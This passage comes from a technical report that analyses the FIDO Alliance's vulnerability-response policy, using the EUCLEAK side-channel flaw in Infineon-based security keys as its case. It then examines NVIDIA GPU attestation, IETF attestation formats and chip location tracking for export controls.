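| Red | An attack is in progress, or attacks at scale are possible with common tools and little skill | Schedule a call with the accredited laboratories and the Alliance's crisis team within 72 hours | 3 business days |
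| Amber | The flaw is likely to lead to an attack that scales, for example because software to exploit it is available | Inform the same two groups within 3 business days | 5 business days |
| Green | An attack is unlikely or would not scale, for example because it needs special or new tools | Inform the laboratories and the working group for security requirements within 5 business days | 14 business days |
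| White | The flaw is outside the scope of FIDO's specifications | Mention it in a monthly bulletin | No score; the process ends |

An amber flaw must therefore have a score within eight business days of disclosure, and a green one within 19. The colour depends mostly on how many people an attack could affect. A flaw that lets a spy copy ministers' security keys only one at a time would probably be green unless someone was already exploiting the flaw.

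The notified groups then score the flaw with the attack-potential tables. The secretariat identifies the affected certified products and sends each vendor a notice with the flaw's type and score. If someone later finds an easier attack, the Alliance can rescore the flaw and send a new notice, which cancels the old one and restarts the vendor's time limit. Suppose an L2 vendor has used 140 of its 150 days when a new notice lowers the score to Basic. The vendor then gets another 90 days, so the more serious finding extends its total time to 230 days.

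### Deadlines at each level

The vendor must first acknowledge the notice and agree to take any required action. How soon it must act depends on the score and the certification level. A dash in the table means the policy has no such row for that level.

| Attack potential | Response due, in business days | L1 | L1+ | L2 | L3 | L3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Rating | 5 | – | – | – | 90 days | 90 days |
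| Basic | 5 | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Enhanced-Basic | 15 | No action | – | 150 days | 150 days | 150 days |
| Moderate | 30 | No action | No action | No action | 365 days | 365 days |
| High | 60 | No action | No action | No action | No action | 365 days |
| Beyond High | None | No action | – | No action | No action | No action |

Suppose an L1 vendor and an L2 vendor use the same faulty code, and the flaw scores 12 points, which is Enhanced-Basic. Both must answer the secretariat within 15 business days. The L2 vendor must then take corrective action within 150 days of the notice, while the L1 vendor can leave the flaw in place and keep its certificate. A relying party that accepts both levels could therefore be dealing with two equally weak devices whose vendors have different obligations.

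Outside L1 and L2, the deadlines don't fit the scoring scales well. The smartcard scale, which evaluators use at L3+, has no category above High, so an L3+ vendor would have to act on every flaw that gets a score. A device can pass its L3 evaluation if the easiest known attack is in the Enhanced Basic range, but the vendor must act if an attack in that range is found after certification. The L1+ table lists no deadline for the easiest attacks, which score No Rating, although the Alliance would presumably treat them as Basic.

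It isn't clear that the deadlines above L2 apply yet. According to a note in the FIDO Alliance's policy, the response process currently covers only L1 and L2, and future versions for higher levels may change the deadlines and required actions. However, the policy also includes complete tables for L1+, L3 and L3+. A bank that pays extra for L3+ keys might expect the strictest follow-up, but can't be sure from the policy that the vendor has any deadline.

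### What counts as corrective action

A vendor can meet the deadline in any of four ways:

- It applies for a new certification and asks the Alliance to revoke the old one.
- It applies for a delta certification, the procedure for minor changes, and submits a plan for releasing the corrected product.
- It asks the Alliance to revoke the certificate of the flawed product.
- It files a dispute because it disagrees with the score.

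A vendor only has to file the application, request or dispute by the deadline, not finish the process, so one that files a dispute on day 149 has taken corrective action in time. The release plan needs only a statement of intent and a timeline, and the Alliance neither monitors nor enforces it. This gives vendors time to fix the flaw properly, since a laboratory may need months to examine a fix. But a relying party can't conclude from a met deadline that anyone has a safer device.

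If the vendor misses a deadline, the Alliance suspends the certificate. After 180 days of suspension, it revokes the certificate permanently. An L2 vendor that acknowledges an Enhanced-Basic flaw and then does nothing faces suspension 150 days after the notice and revocation after 330 days. If it doesn't acknowledge the notice, revocation comes after 195 days. For a Moderate flaw at L3 or L3+, the tables allow 545 days before revocation.

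The policy is less clear about how a suspension ends. One part requires changes that resolve the flaw and an approved delta certification. Another lets the vendor lift the suspension by taking any of the four corrective actions, which would include filing a dispute.

### EUCLEAK

On 19 April 2024 the security company NinjaLab told Yubico it had found a way to copy the secret keys in Yubico's products. The flaw was in a cryptographic library from Infineon, which made the secure element in those products. NinjaLab called the attack EUCLEAK, after the Euclidean algorithm in the faulty code.

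The library leaked information while it created signatures with ECDSA, the signature method that FIDO devices use by default. For each signature, the device picks a fresh secret number *k* and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r·d*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is a hash of the signed message and *n* is a public constant. The numbers *r* and *s* together form the signature. An attacker who holds the device can learn everything in this equation except *k* and *d*. If the attacker also finds out *k*, the private key follows from

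*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s·k* − *h*) mod *n*

The leak came from the calculation of *k*⁻¹. Infineon's library used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose length and pattern depend on the input. The chip gives off a faint electromagnetic signal during each step, so the researchers could time the steps with a probe close to the chip and work back to *k*. A constant-time algorithm, which takes equally long for every input, prevents this leak.

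The attacker needs to have the device in hand and open its casing. NinjaLab needed a few minutes of measurements, roughly €10,000 of equipment and about a day of computation. To keep the theft secret, the attacker also has to reassemble the key and return it before the owner notices. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack, so it doesn't depend on skills that only its discoverers have.

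According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level, where evaluators are supposed to look for leaks of this kind. FIDO relies on evaluations like these as outside evidence at L3 and L3+.

### Which devices had the flaw

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) listed these products:

- YubiKey 5 Series, including the FIPS and CSPN versions, with firmware older than 5.7 (CSPN is a French government security certificate)
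- Security Key Series with firmware older than 5.7
- YubiKey Bio Series with firmware older than 5.7.2
- YubiHSM 2, a device that protects keys for servers, with firmware older than 2.4.0

The German maker Swissbit had the same problem. Its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* lists the iShield Key Pro and iShield Key FIDO2 with firmware older than 3.35.0 as affected. Feitian's current keys were not affected, even those with an Infineon chip, because Feitian uses its own cryptographic library. NinjaLab did find the flaw in an old Feitian smart card that is no longer sold.

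Neither Yubico nor Swissbit could repair keys already in customers' hands. Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates because it thinks an update mechanism could introduce new flaws. It released firmware 5.7, which uses Yubico's own cryptographic library, 32 days after NinjaLab's report, but only on new keys. Yubico rated the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and offered no general replacement programme. It advised customers to keep their keys in their possession and to promptly remove any lost or stolen key from their accounts.

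That advice works if the owner notices the loss. If an attacker takes a key overnight and puts it back, the owner has no missing key to report. For organizations, Yubico suggested shorter sessions and more frequent logins, so that an employee would notice a missing key sooner.

The same faulty library had different consequences for the two vendors. On a YubiKey, an attacker also needs the PIN or fingerprint if the site created the login key with the strictest user-verification setting. With a weaker setting, the attacker can instead use the credential ID, a label that the site reveals when it asks for the key. The attacker can get this label by entering the account's username, along with the password if the site asks for one first.

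An attacker who has an affected iShield key and knows a site's identifier, usually its domain name, can extract a login key stored on the device without the PIN. Swissbit therefore warned that passwordless login with the device and a PIN effectively depends on one factor, possession of the device. It considered the attack realistic mainly for nation-states and similarly well-funded groups, and told people who might be their targets to stop using the old devices for passwordless login.

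Government customers had a further problem, because firmware 5.7 for the FIPS series was still waiting for validation when Yubico published its advisory. A federal agency that needed a FIPS-validated YubiKey could buy either a validated one with the flaw or a corrected one that was still unvalidated. Infineon's patched library had likewise not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, as far as NinjaLab knew. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) later recertified Infineon Trusted Platform Modules with corrected software under three new certificates, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

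### How EUCLEAK would score

EUCLEAK looks like a green flaw, because the attack needs special tools and has to be repeated for each device. The secretariat might even argue that it is white at L1 and L2, since neither level covers physical attackers. The flaw would then get no score, and vendors would get no notice of it.

If the flaw does get a score, the score depends on whether the attacker wants to copy a particular person's login key or extract the attestation key that a whole batch of devices shares. Yubico acknowledged that someone with the attestation key could build a fake YubiKey that passes attestation checks. To get that key, the attacker can buy an old YubiKey rather than steal one.

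Suppose an expert repeats the published attack within a day, using specialized equipment. On the L1/L2 scale, the two aims would score as follows.

| Factor | Copy a victim's login key | Extract the attestation key from a purchased device |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: one day | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise: expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge: public | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 (moderate) | 0 (unlimited) |
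| Equipment: specialized | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **14** | **10** |
| **Attack potential** | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| **Corrective action at L1** | None | None |
| **Corrective action at L2** | None | Within 150 days |

The labels stay the same if the attack takes a week or needs several experts, but they change if the evaluators count the original research as part of the attack. An attack that takes more than six months to develop from nothing scores 19 points for time alone, which raises both totals above 25. The flaw would then be Beyond High, and the vendor wouldn't have to reply. The lower score makes more sense for a relying party, because future attackers can read the paper.

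The two-phase smartcard scale, which scores identification and exploitation separately, avoids this choice. Suppose identification takes an expert more than a month with specialized equipment, public information and freely available test cards. That gives 13 points (5 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment). Exploitation within a day by another expert adds 11 (3 for time, 4 for expertise and 4 for equipment). The total of 24 is enough for L3 but one point short of L3+. If both phases need multiple experts, the total rises to 28, which is enough for L3+. Neither total reaches the 31 points required for AVA_VAN.5, the strictest grade.

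Yubico could have met its obligations by certifying firmware 5.7, whichever score the Alliance chose. The deadlines apply to the certificate, and the process does not require a vendor to replace or recall devices already sold.

### What reaches relying parties

The FIDO Alliance treats reports of flaws as confidential. The security secretariat may not tell anyone else, even other Alliance staff, which vendor or product has a flaw or how to reproduce it. It can share anonymized information if the vendor approves. Caution is justified because some members of the working group that advises on flaws compete with the affected vendor, and because a leak could help attackers before a fix exists.

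The rule is hard to reconcile with the triage deadlines. The secretariat has five business days to inform the laboratories and the working group of a green flaw, but it needs the vendor's approval first, and the policy doesn't cover what happens if the vendor refuses or takes too long.

Relying parties aren't on the list of people to inform at any stage. They learn something only when a certification changes state, because the secretariat must then update the model's status in the BLOB if the vendor has published its metadata. The secretariat can use `REVOKED` for a revocation, but none of the twenty status values means "suspended". The Alliance could publish one of the compromise warnings instead, but the certification policy doesn't assign these warnings to any step of the process.

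An L2 vendor might acknowledge an Enhanced-Basic flaw and then ignore it. Scoring the flaw can take up to 19 business days. Suspension follows 150 days after the notice, and revocation 330 days after it. Unless the Alliance publishes a separate warning, a server that reads the BLOB every day could keep accepting the model as L2 for almost a year after the report, even though the certificate would be suspended for the last six months. Adding a "suspended" value would help only partly, because older servers would ignore it.

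Outsiders can't tell whether the Alliance ran this procedure for EUCLEAK, because the notices are confidential. By definition, the status value `USER_KEY_PHYSICAL_COMPROMISE` fits the flaw well for the login keys, and `ATTESTATION_KEY_COMPROMISE` does for the attestation keys. Neither Yubico nor Swissbit mentions the BLOB in its advisory. To find out whether and when the Alliance issued a warning there, a relying party has to look up the AAGUID of each affected model and read the dates of its status reports. If an entry has no such warning, the bank in the earlier example would keep accepting the model under its own rules.

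In practice, the vendors' advisories contained the details that administrators needed. Yubico published its advisory on 3 September 2024, 137 days after NinjaLab's report and 105 days after the corrected firmware came out. Anyone who bought a key from older stock in those 105 days had no public warning. Keeping quiet while a vendor prepares a fix is normal, and here the delay also gave Yubico time to correct the YubiHSM, whose new firmware it announced the day before the advisory.

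An administrator acting on the advisories needed more than an AAGUID. Swissbit lists two AAGUIDs, but only keys with firmware older than 3.35.0 are affected, so blocking the AAGUIDs would also reject corrected keys. Filtering by firmware version would be more precise, but it would catch a counterfeit only if the version comes from the signed attestation certificate, since an attacker with a stolen attestation key can make up everything else in the reply.

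### Two earlier cases

In 2017 a different research team found a flaw, now known as ROCA, in Infineon's code for generating RSA keys, another type of cryptographic key. To save time, the code built its prime numbers with a method Infineon called "Fast Prime", which gave the keys a recognizable structure. An attacker could calculate the private key from the public key without touching the device. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* quotes the researchers' estimate that breaking a 2048-bit key would take about 50 years on a single processor, or a month on 600 processors. A 1024-bit key took less than 45 processor-days.

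Infineon had used the same method in the firmware of a Trusted Platform Module with a Common Criteria certificate. Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* also listed smart cards for signatures among the products that could have the flaw. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* listed "TPMs in millions of computers" and products from several smart card and token vendors. On the YubiKey 4, the flaw weakened keys for smart card login and email encryption if the device had generated them itself. FIDO logins were safe because they didn't use RSA. Seven years later, EUCLEAK did affect FIDO by default, and Yubico recommended RSA as one of the ways to avoid it.

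ROCA came before the first certifications at L1 and L2, so it didn't test FIDO's procedure.

The second case was Yubico's own mistake. In June 2019 the company announced that YubiKey FIPS keys with firmware 4.4.2 and 4.4.4 used partly predictable random numbers just after power-up. The self-tests that FIPS requires had left data in the memory reserved for random values. In ECDSA signatures, up to 80 of the 256 bits of the random value *k* could be predictable, so an attacker with several of these signatures might have been able to calculate the private key. Yubico replaced the keys for free with ones running firmware 4.4.5, which had already received its FIPS certificate.

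Yubico's two responses differ mostly because the attacks required different kinds of access. In 2019, collecting signatures could be enough, so telling customers to look after their keys would not have helped much. In 2024, the attacker had to have the key, and Yubico decided that customers could manage the risk. FIDO's policy leaves that decision to the vendor in both cases.

### One library beneath many certificates

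An organization might give its administrators a YubiKey as their main key and an iShield key as a backup, so that a flaw in one vendor's product doesn't affect both. Before the corrected firmware came out, this would not have protected them from EUCLEAK, because both keys used the same Infineon library even though they had separate vendors, AAGUIDs, metadata statements and FIDO certificates.

The metadata would not have revealed this. `secure_element` describes a type of protection, not its supplier. Even the chip's name would have been an unreliable guide. Feitian's current keys use Infineon chips without the faulty library, and heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that German identity cards, some of which contain Infineon chips, were not vulnerable. To predict which products had the flaw, a relying party needed to know which cryptographic library and version each one used.

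The public record of the flaw was not much help either. NVD's *CVE-2024-45678 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, names Yubico's products first and adds only that other uses of an Infineon library "may also be affected". An administrator who searched the description for "Swissbit" or "iShield" would have found nothing. NinjaLab had applied for its own entry, was rejected, and then asked for the description to be changed. Phoenix Contact (2025), an industrial equipment company, repeated the Yubico description in a January 2025 advisory about dongles that store software licences.

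Vendors also learned of the flaw at different times. Yubico knew in April 2024 and had new firmware in May. Swissbit learned in September, the month the flaw became public, and had a fix in October, so its customers had no corrected product to buy in the first weeks after publication. FIDO's process might have shortened the delay, because the secretariat can alert every vendor it knows to be affected. To do so, it would need a record of the components in each certified product. At L3 and above, it could identify many of the chips from the outside certificates named on the FIDO certificate. For an L1 or L2 key, it would have to look for the component in the vendor's questionnaire or the laboratory's report.

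Rival chip makers had to answer the same question from their customers. STMicroelectronics stated that its certified products were safe because they calculate the inverse of *k* with a constant-time algorithm. Its statement covers products certified under any of several schemes at a level that includes resistance to side-channel attacks, which exploit signals such as timing or radiation. Infineon's chips had passed evaluations that should have covered the same attacks, so a buyer could not have known from the certificates alone which company had the safer code.

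## Reading an attestation from an AI chip

An accelerator in a data center can also sign a statement about itself. A cloud customer might ask for one before sending a GPU the weights of a valuable model. Unlike an authenticator's attestation, the statement includes measurements, which are hashes of the chip's firmware and configuration. The chip can also produce a new statement on request, whereas an authenticator normally attests only once, at registration.

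NVIDIA built the first commercial system of this kind for GPUs, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). It is part of the company's confidential computing mode, which protects data while the GPU is using it, even from the people who run the machine. NVIDIA has published only part of the design, so the researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between the components of an H100 system.

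### Who does what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), from the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), names the roles in such a check. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence under a policy and issues an attestation result, which a relying party uses to decide whether to trust the attester.

An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the attester's hardware. A reference value provider publishes the measurements the verifier should expect.

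RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al., 2023) lists FIDO biometric authentication as a use case, and most of the roles it defines have a FIDO counterpart.

| Role | In FIDO | For an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The authenticator | The GPU, along with the processor and virtual machine that use it |
| Endorser | The vendor, through its attestation certificates, and arguably the FIDO Alliance, through its certifications | NVIDIA, through its device certificates |
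| Reference value provider | No close counterpart; the BLOB can name a firmware version, but the server has no firmware hash to compare | NVIDIA, through signed manifests |
| Verifier | Usually the relying party's own server | NVIDIA's online service, or software that the customer runs |
| Relying party | The website, employer or agency | Whoever decides whether to trust the machine with data |

In the last column, NVIDIA can fill three of the five roles. A customer can avoid NVIDIA's online verifier by running the checks itself, but still depends on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. A website that checks an authenticator also relies on the vendor's certificates, but it gets the certification level from the FIDO Alliance. NVIDIA's attestation has no equivalent outside party.

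RFC 9334 also describes two ways for a result to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester gets a result from a verifier and presents it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. The passport model saves work if many parties want to check the same machine, but each must make sure that the result is recent.

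### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable device identity key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware, so the attestation key changes if the measured firmware changes. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

The verifier carries out these steps:

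1. It generates a nonce, a random number that the GPU must include in its report. An old report would contain the wrong number.
2. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its two keys, and the NVIDIA driver supplies three more that lead to the company's root certificate.
3. It replaces the supplied root with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't slip in a false one, and checks the signatures in the chain.
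4. It asks NVIDIA's status service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. It requests the attestation report, which the GPU signs with its attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.
6. It checks the report's signature and nonce.
7. It downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for that driver and VBIOS, and verifies their signatures through a separate chain of certificates.
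8. It compares the measurements with the reference values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
9. If everything matches, it reports success, and the user can allow the GPU to start work.

In step 4, the verifier learns the current status of an individual chip's certificate, whereas a FIDO server relies on its stored copy of the BLOB. However, NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows that each status request includes the certificate's identifier, so NVIDIA can see which chip someone is checking.

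Each GPU has its own device identity key, so someone who stole a key could imitate only that GPU, and NVIDIA could revoke the key without affecting other GPUs. Unlike FIDO's batch certificates, the GPU's certificate also identifies the individual device. That may well be an advantage in a data center, where an auditor may want to recognize each chip.

### Reading the result

A customer can leave the checks to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, describe how the service takes the GPU's report, fetches the reference values, checks the certificates and returns a signed token. The service itself runs in an attested enclave, a protected area of a cloud computer.

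NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines every entry in the token. The following are the most useful to a relying party.

| Claim | What the relying party learns |
|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether the attestation succeeded as a whole |
| `eat_nonce` | Which request the token answers |
| `hwmodel` and `ueid` | The GPU model and an identifier for the device |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` and `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | The driver and firmware versions |
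| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the reference values |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Whether the certificates are valid, when they expire and why NVIDIA revoked any of them |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot, which blocks unsigned firmware at start-up, is on |
| `dbgstat` | Whether someone can use the GPU's debugging functions |
| `x-nvidia-attestation-warning` | Whether NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold |

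A hold is a revocation that the issuer can lift. It lets NVIDIA tell relying parties about a suspicion before making a final decision. FIDO has no equivalent status value.

The amount of detail depends on the token's version. Version 2.0 reports certificate checks only as true or false, while version 3.0 separates expired from revoked certificates and gives the reason. A relying party that accepts recently expired certificates but not revoked ones therefore needs version 3.0. In version 1.0, NVIDIA's online verifier could list the measurements that didn't match, but version 3.0 has no claim for this. An administrator who sees `fail` has to look elsewhere for the cause, which could be an attack or just an outdated driver.

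### The processor beside the GPU

A GPU can run in NVIDIA's confidential mode only with a host processor that has a similar mode, either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). The processor runs a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the operator of the host computer can't read. This virtual machine controls the GPU's settings and holds the customer's data before it goes to the GPU.

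A relying party therefore needs two reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the combination for Intel hosts. The processor signs a TDX quote containing measurements of the virtual machine, and the GPU adds its own report. A relying party that checked only the GPU's report could send its data to a genuine GPU through a virtual machine that copies everything to someone else.

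Intel's Trust Authority service appraises the TDX evidence, and NVIDIA's service acts as a second, independent verifier for the GPU. AMD's processors can be used instead of Intel's. Gu and colleagues used a machine with two AMD processors and eight H100s, although at the time only one of the GPUs could work with a confidential virtual machine. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the processor's part is similar to the GPU's, in that the relying party receives a report, signed by the processor, with measurements from when the virtual machine started.

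These reports from Intel and AMD processors don't cover the two companies' own accelerators. Nor can a verifier use NVIDIA's certificates and reference values for a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend chip. For each maker, it would need:

- a root certificate that it can trust
- a way to find out whether the maker has revoked a chip's certificate
- signed reference values for every firmware version in use
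- a definition of each claim in the report

Without these, an outsider can't check a maker's attestations independently, however secure the hardware is. Gu and colleagues mention research on confidential computing for other accelerators, such as IPUs and NPUs, but published designs aren't enough for a verifier, who needs certificates and reference values for the actual product in the data center.

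### Formats that several vendors can share

If every vendor used its own format, a verifier would need separate software for each. The IETF has been working on common formats for the attestation result and the reference values.

The first is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed set of claims about a device. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025) define the format in RFC 9711, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, to help a relying party determine "the type and degree of trust" to place in a device. NVIDIA's result tokens use this format, but not all of its options. For example, RFC 9711 has five values for debug status, which distinguish a device whose debugging is permanently off from one whose debugging has been off only since the last start. NVIDIA's token has only "enabled" and "disabled".

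CoRIM, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, is a format for reference values. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the company's network cards, data processing units and the NVLink switches that connect GPUs. For GPUs, NVIDIA's token documentation still refers to manifests in an older format, SWID. A common format lets a verifier read reference values from different makers with the same software, but the verifier still has to decide whether to trust each maker.

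*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third format, which grades the result. It gives a single result for a machine with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The authors work for Intel, NVIDIA and Microsoft. The proposal is an IETF draft from May 2026, not a finished standard.

The draft gives each component a status and a "trustworthiness vector", a set of separate scores for aspects such as hardware, configuration and software. The vector comes from another IETF draft, AR4SI. The machine as a whole also gets a status, and the authors currently prefer to base it on the weakest component. For each measured part of the GPU, the verifier also records one of three outcomes:

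- matched, if the reference manifest contains the part and the values agree
- unmatched, if the manifest doesn't contain the part
- mismatched, if the manifest contains the part but the values differ

The draft's sample token shows why a relying party should read beyond the overall status.

| Part of the machine | Status | Details in the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | Affirming | All components are bound to each other |
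| Intel processor | Affirming | Security status "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories |
| Virtual machine | Affirming | Secure boot is on and debugging is off |
| GPU | Affirming | No mismatches, but the fuses and some firmware are unmatched |

A relying party that read only the first row would not know that the processor had missed security updates. The example is invented and not entirely consistent, since the GPU's model field decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, while the matched parts are labeled GB100, a Blackwell chip. The example doesn't show how a real verifier would treat outdated firmware, but a verifier could issue this kind of result if its policy allowed it.

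"Affirming" therefore means only that the component satisfied the verifier's policy. Verifiers with different policies could reach different results from the same evidence, so the token can include a policy identifier. A FIDO level doesn't depend on who reads it. It records the outcome of an evaluation done before the device reached the customer, while an attestation result describes the state of one machine at one moment.

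### Is there a place for a certification level?

RFC 9711 defines a claim called `dloas`, short for "Digital Letters of Approval". A letter of approval confirms that a product has passed a certification, so a verifier could use the claim to find a chip's certificate.

NVIDIA's token doesn't include this claim or any other for a certification level, and neither does the draft by Kostal and colleagues. A verifier that put a certification level in the draft's hardware score would confuse how well a type of chip resists attack with whether this particular chip passed today's checks. A chip can run the wrong firmware despite having an excellent certificate, or match every reference value without being certified.

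NVIDIA uses CoRIM to share expected measurements for its products. A matching measurement shows which firmware is running, but not whether anyone has evaluated it. For now, a relying party that cares about certification has to take the model and firmware version from the token and look up the evaluation elsewhere, much as a website looks up an AAGUID in the BLOB.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

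If all the checks succeed and nobody has stolen the keys, the relying party knows that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, with the firmware and settings NVIDIA expects. It knows much less about how someone is using the GPU.

**The owner.** NVIDIA's token identifies the chip but not the company that bought it. The TDX evidence has a field called `tdx_mrowner`, but software sets it to identify the owner of the virtual machine, and it is all zeros in the draft's sample. To link a chip to a legal owner, someone has to keep a register of sales and match it to the device identifiers.

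*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes NVIDIA's attestation mechanisms as strong, but points out that they don't show where the machine is. A GPU moved from Singapore to another country would still have the same keys and firmware, so it would pass the same checks. RFC 9711 defines a location claim, but NVIDIA's token doesn't use it. Even if it did, the chip would need a trustworthy way to determine its location.

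The GPU measures its firmware and configuration, not the programs that customers run on it. The CPU's report includes measurements of the virtual machine, so a relying party that knows the expected values can tell that the machine started with an approved software image. But the measurements would be identical whether that image was used to train a small model for a hospital or to help train a very large language model.

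**Changes after attestation.** An attestation applies only to the moment the verifier collected the evidence. The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes the hardware stays the same afterwards, and requires the operator to block changes such as plugging in another GPU. Its sample token is valid for eight hours, but a relying party with stricter needs could ask for new evidence more often.

**Groups of GPUs.** The same draft assumes that GPUs don't exchange confidential data directly with each other, but large models usually run on many connected GPUs that do. Blackwell systems can encrypt these connections, so the hardware already supports a setup that the proposed result format doesn't cover.

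A relying party also learns nothing about chips that never respond. Valid attestations from 1,000 GPUs don't prove that an operator has only 1,000.

### NVIDIA's location software in 2026

NVIDIA has been developing separate software that could help locate chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional feature, which the company had shown privately by December 2025, that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers.

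Such a delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a message and gets the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the network is slow, the chip is closer than this limit. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* doubted that the method could locate a GPU more precisely than by country. Knowing the country may be enough for export controls, except near a border.

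NVIDIA made the product that followed, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. A data center operator installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service. It also collects signed measurements from the GPUs, daily or on demand, and NVIDIA's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can only monitor Hopper chips, even though they support attestation in confidential mode.

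At first, taking part was mostly optional for operators. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling for this reason. NVIDIA later required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even then, the company did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

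On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced a wider requirement, under which all neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA as saying that customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. The software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

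It isn't clear how strong the location evidence will be. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that NVIDIA hadn't announced a start date or exactly how an audit would verify location. The company will keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery, so it evidently doesn't regard the software as a full substitute for visits. The new rule affects only companies that deal openly with NVIDIA. Someone who has bought smuggled GPUs has no reason to install the program, and it couldn't disable the chips even if they did.

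A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a customer in one country can rent a GPU in another. In November 2026, the US government addressed this with new remote-access rules. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA plans to apply the remote-access rules worldwide. Enforcing them requires customer information that no chip can attest.

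### Attacks on the hardware behind the attestation

An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that protects the keys and measurements. NVIDIA's design assumes an attacker who may control the host's operating system, watch the connection between processor and GPU, replace firmware or remove the GPU from the machine. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside. L3+ is the FIDO level meant to resist an attacker who opens the package.

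Gu and colleagues say such attacks are excluded because they are difficult and likely to destroy an expensive chip. That is more reassuring to a cloud customer than to a party that suspects the data center's owner. The owner has the hardware for years, can work on it in private and may have thousands of chips to practise on.

The host processor is another possible weak point. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies, half of them from 2025 or 2026, that found security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP (the current version of SEV) and Intel's TDX. If an attacker uses one of these flaws to break into the confidential virtual machine, the GPU's protection fails too, even though the GPU is still genuine and has the right firmware. A relying party can't make up for a weak processor by checking the GPU more carefully.

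Gu and colleagues say that the flaws need prompt updates to firmware and microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. The attestation can help enforce this, because a TDX result can include the processor's update status and the numbers of the relevant Intel advisories. The relying party still has to decide how long it will accept an outdated machine. It also may not get an update for every flaw, because a vendor can decline to treat an attack outside its stated threat model as a defect. In that case, the attestation will continue to succeed.

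The researchers also found weaknesses in NVIDIA's own design and reported them to the company. The H100 encrypted the contents of commands between processor and GPU, but left most of the information sent with them readable. A malicious host could use that information to follow the GPU's activity and possibly interfere with the order of commands. They also tested which of the GPU's control registers a host could still read in confidential mode. Out of about 4.2 million reads, 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them reveals anything useful to an attacker.

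None of this would make an attestation fail. The reference values describe the firmware that NVIDIA released, including any flaws in it, so a GPU with a design weakness still matches them.

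## Comparing the security evaluations behind different vendors' chips

FIDO uses certification levels to rate how well an authenticator resists attack, but accelerators have no such scale. A verifier would have to rely on schemes designed for encryption products, smart cards and small connected devices, or on a newer review program for data center hardware.

### The candidate schemes

| Scheme | What evaluators examine | Who evaluates | Grades | Physical attacks | Form of the public result |
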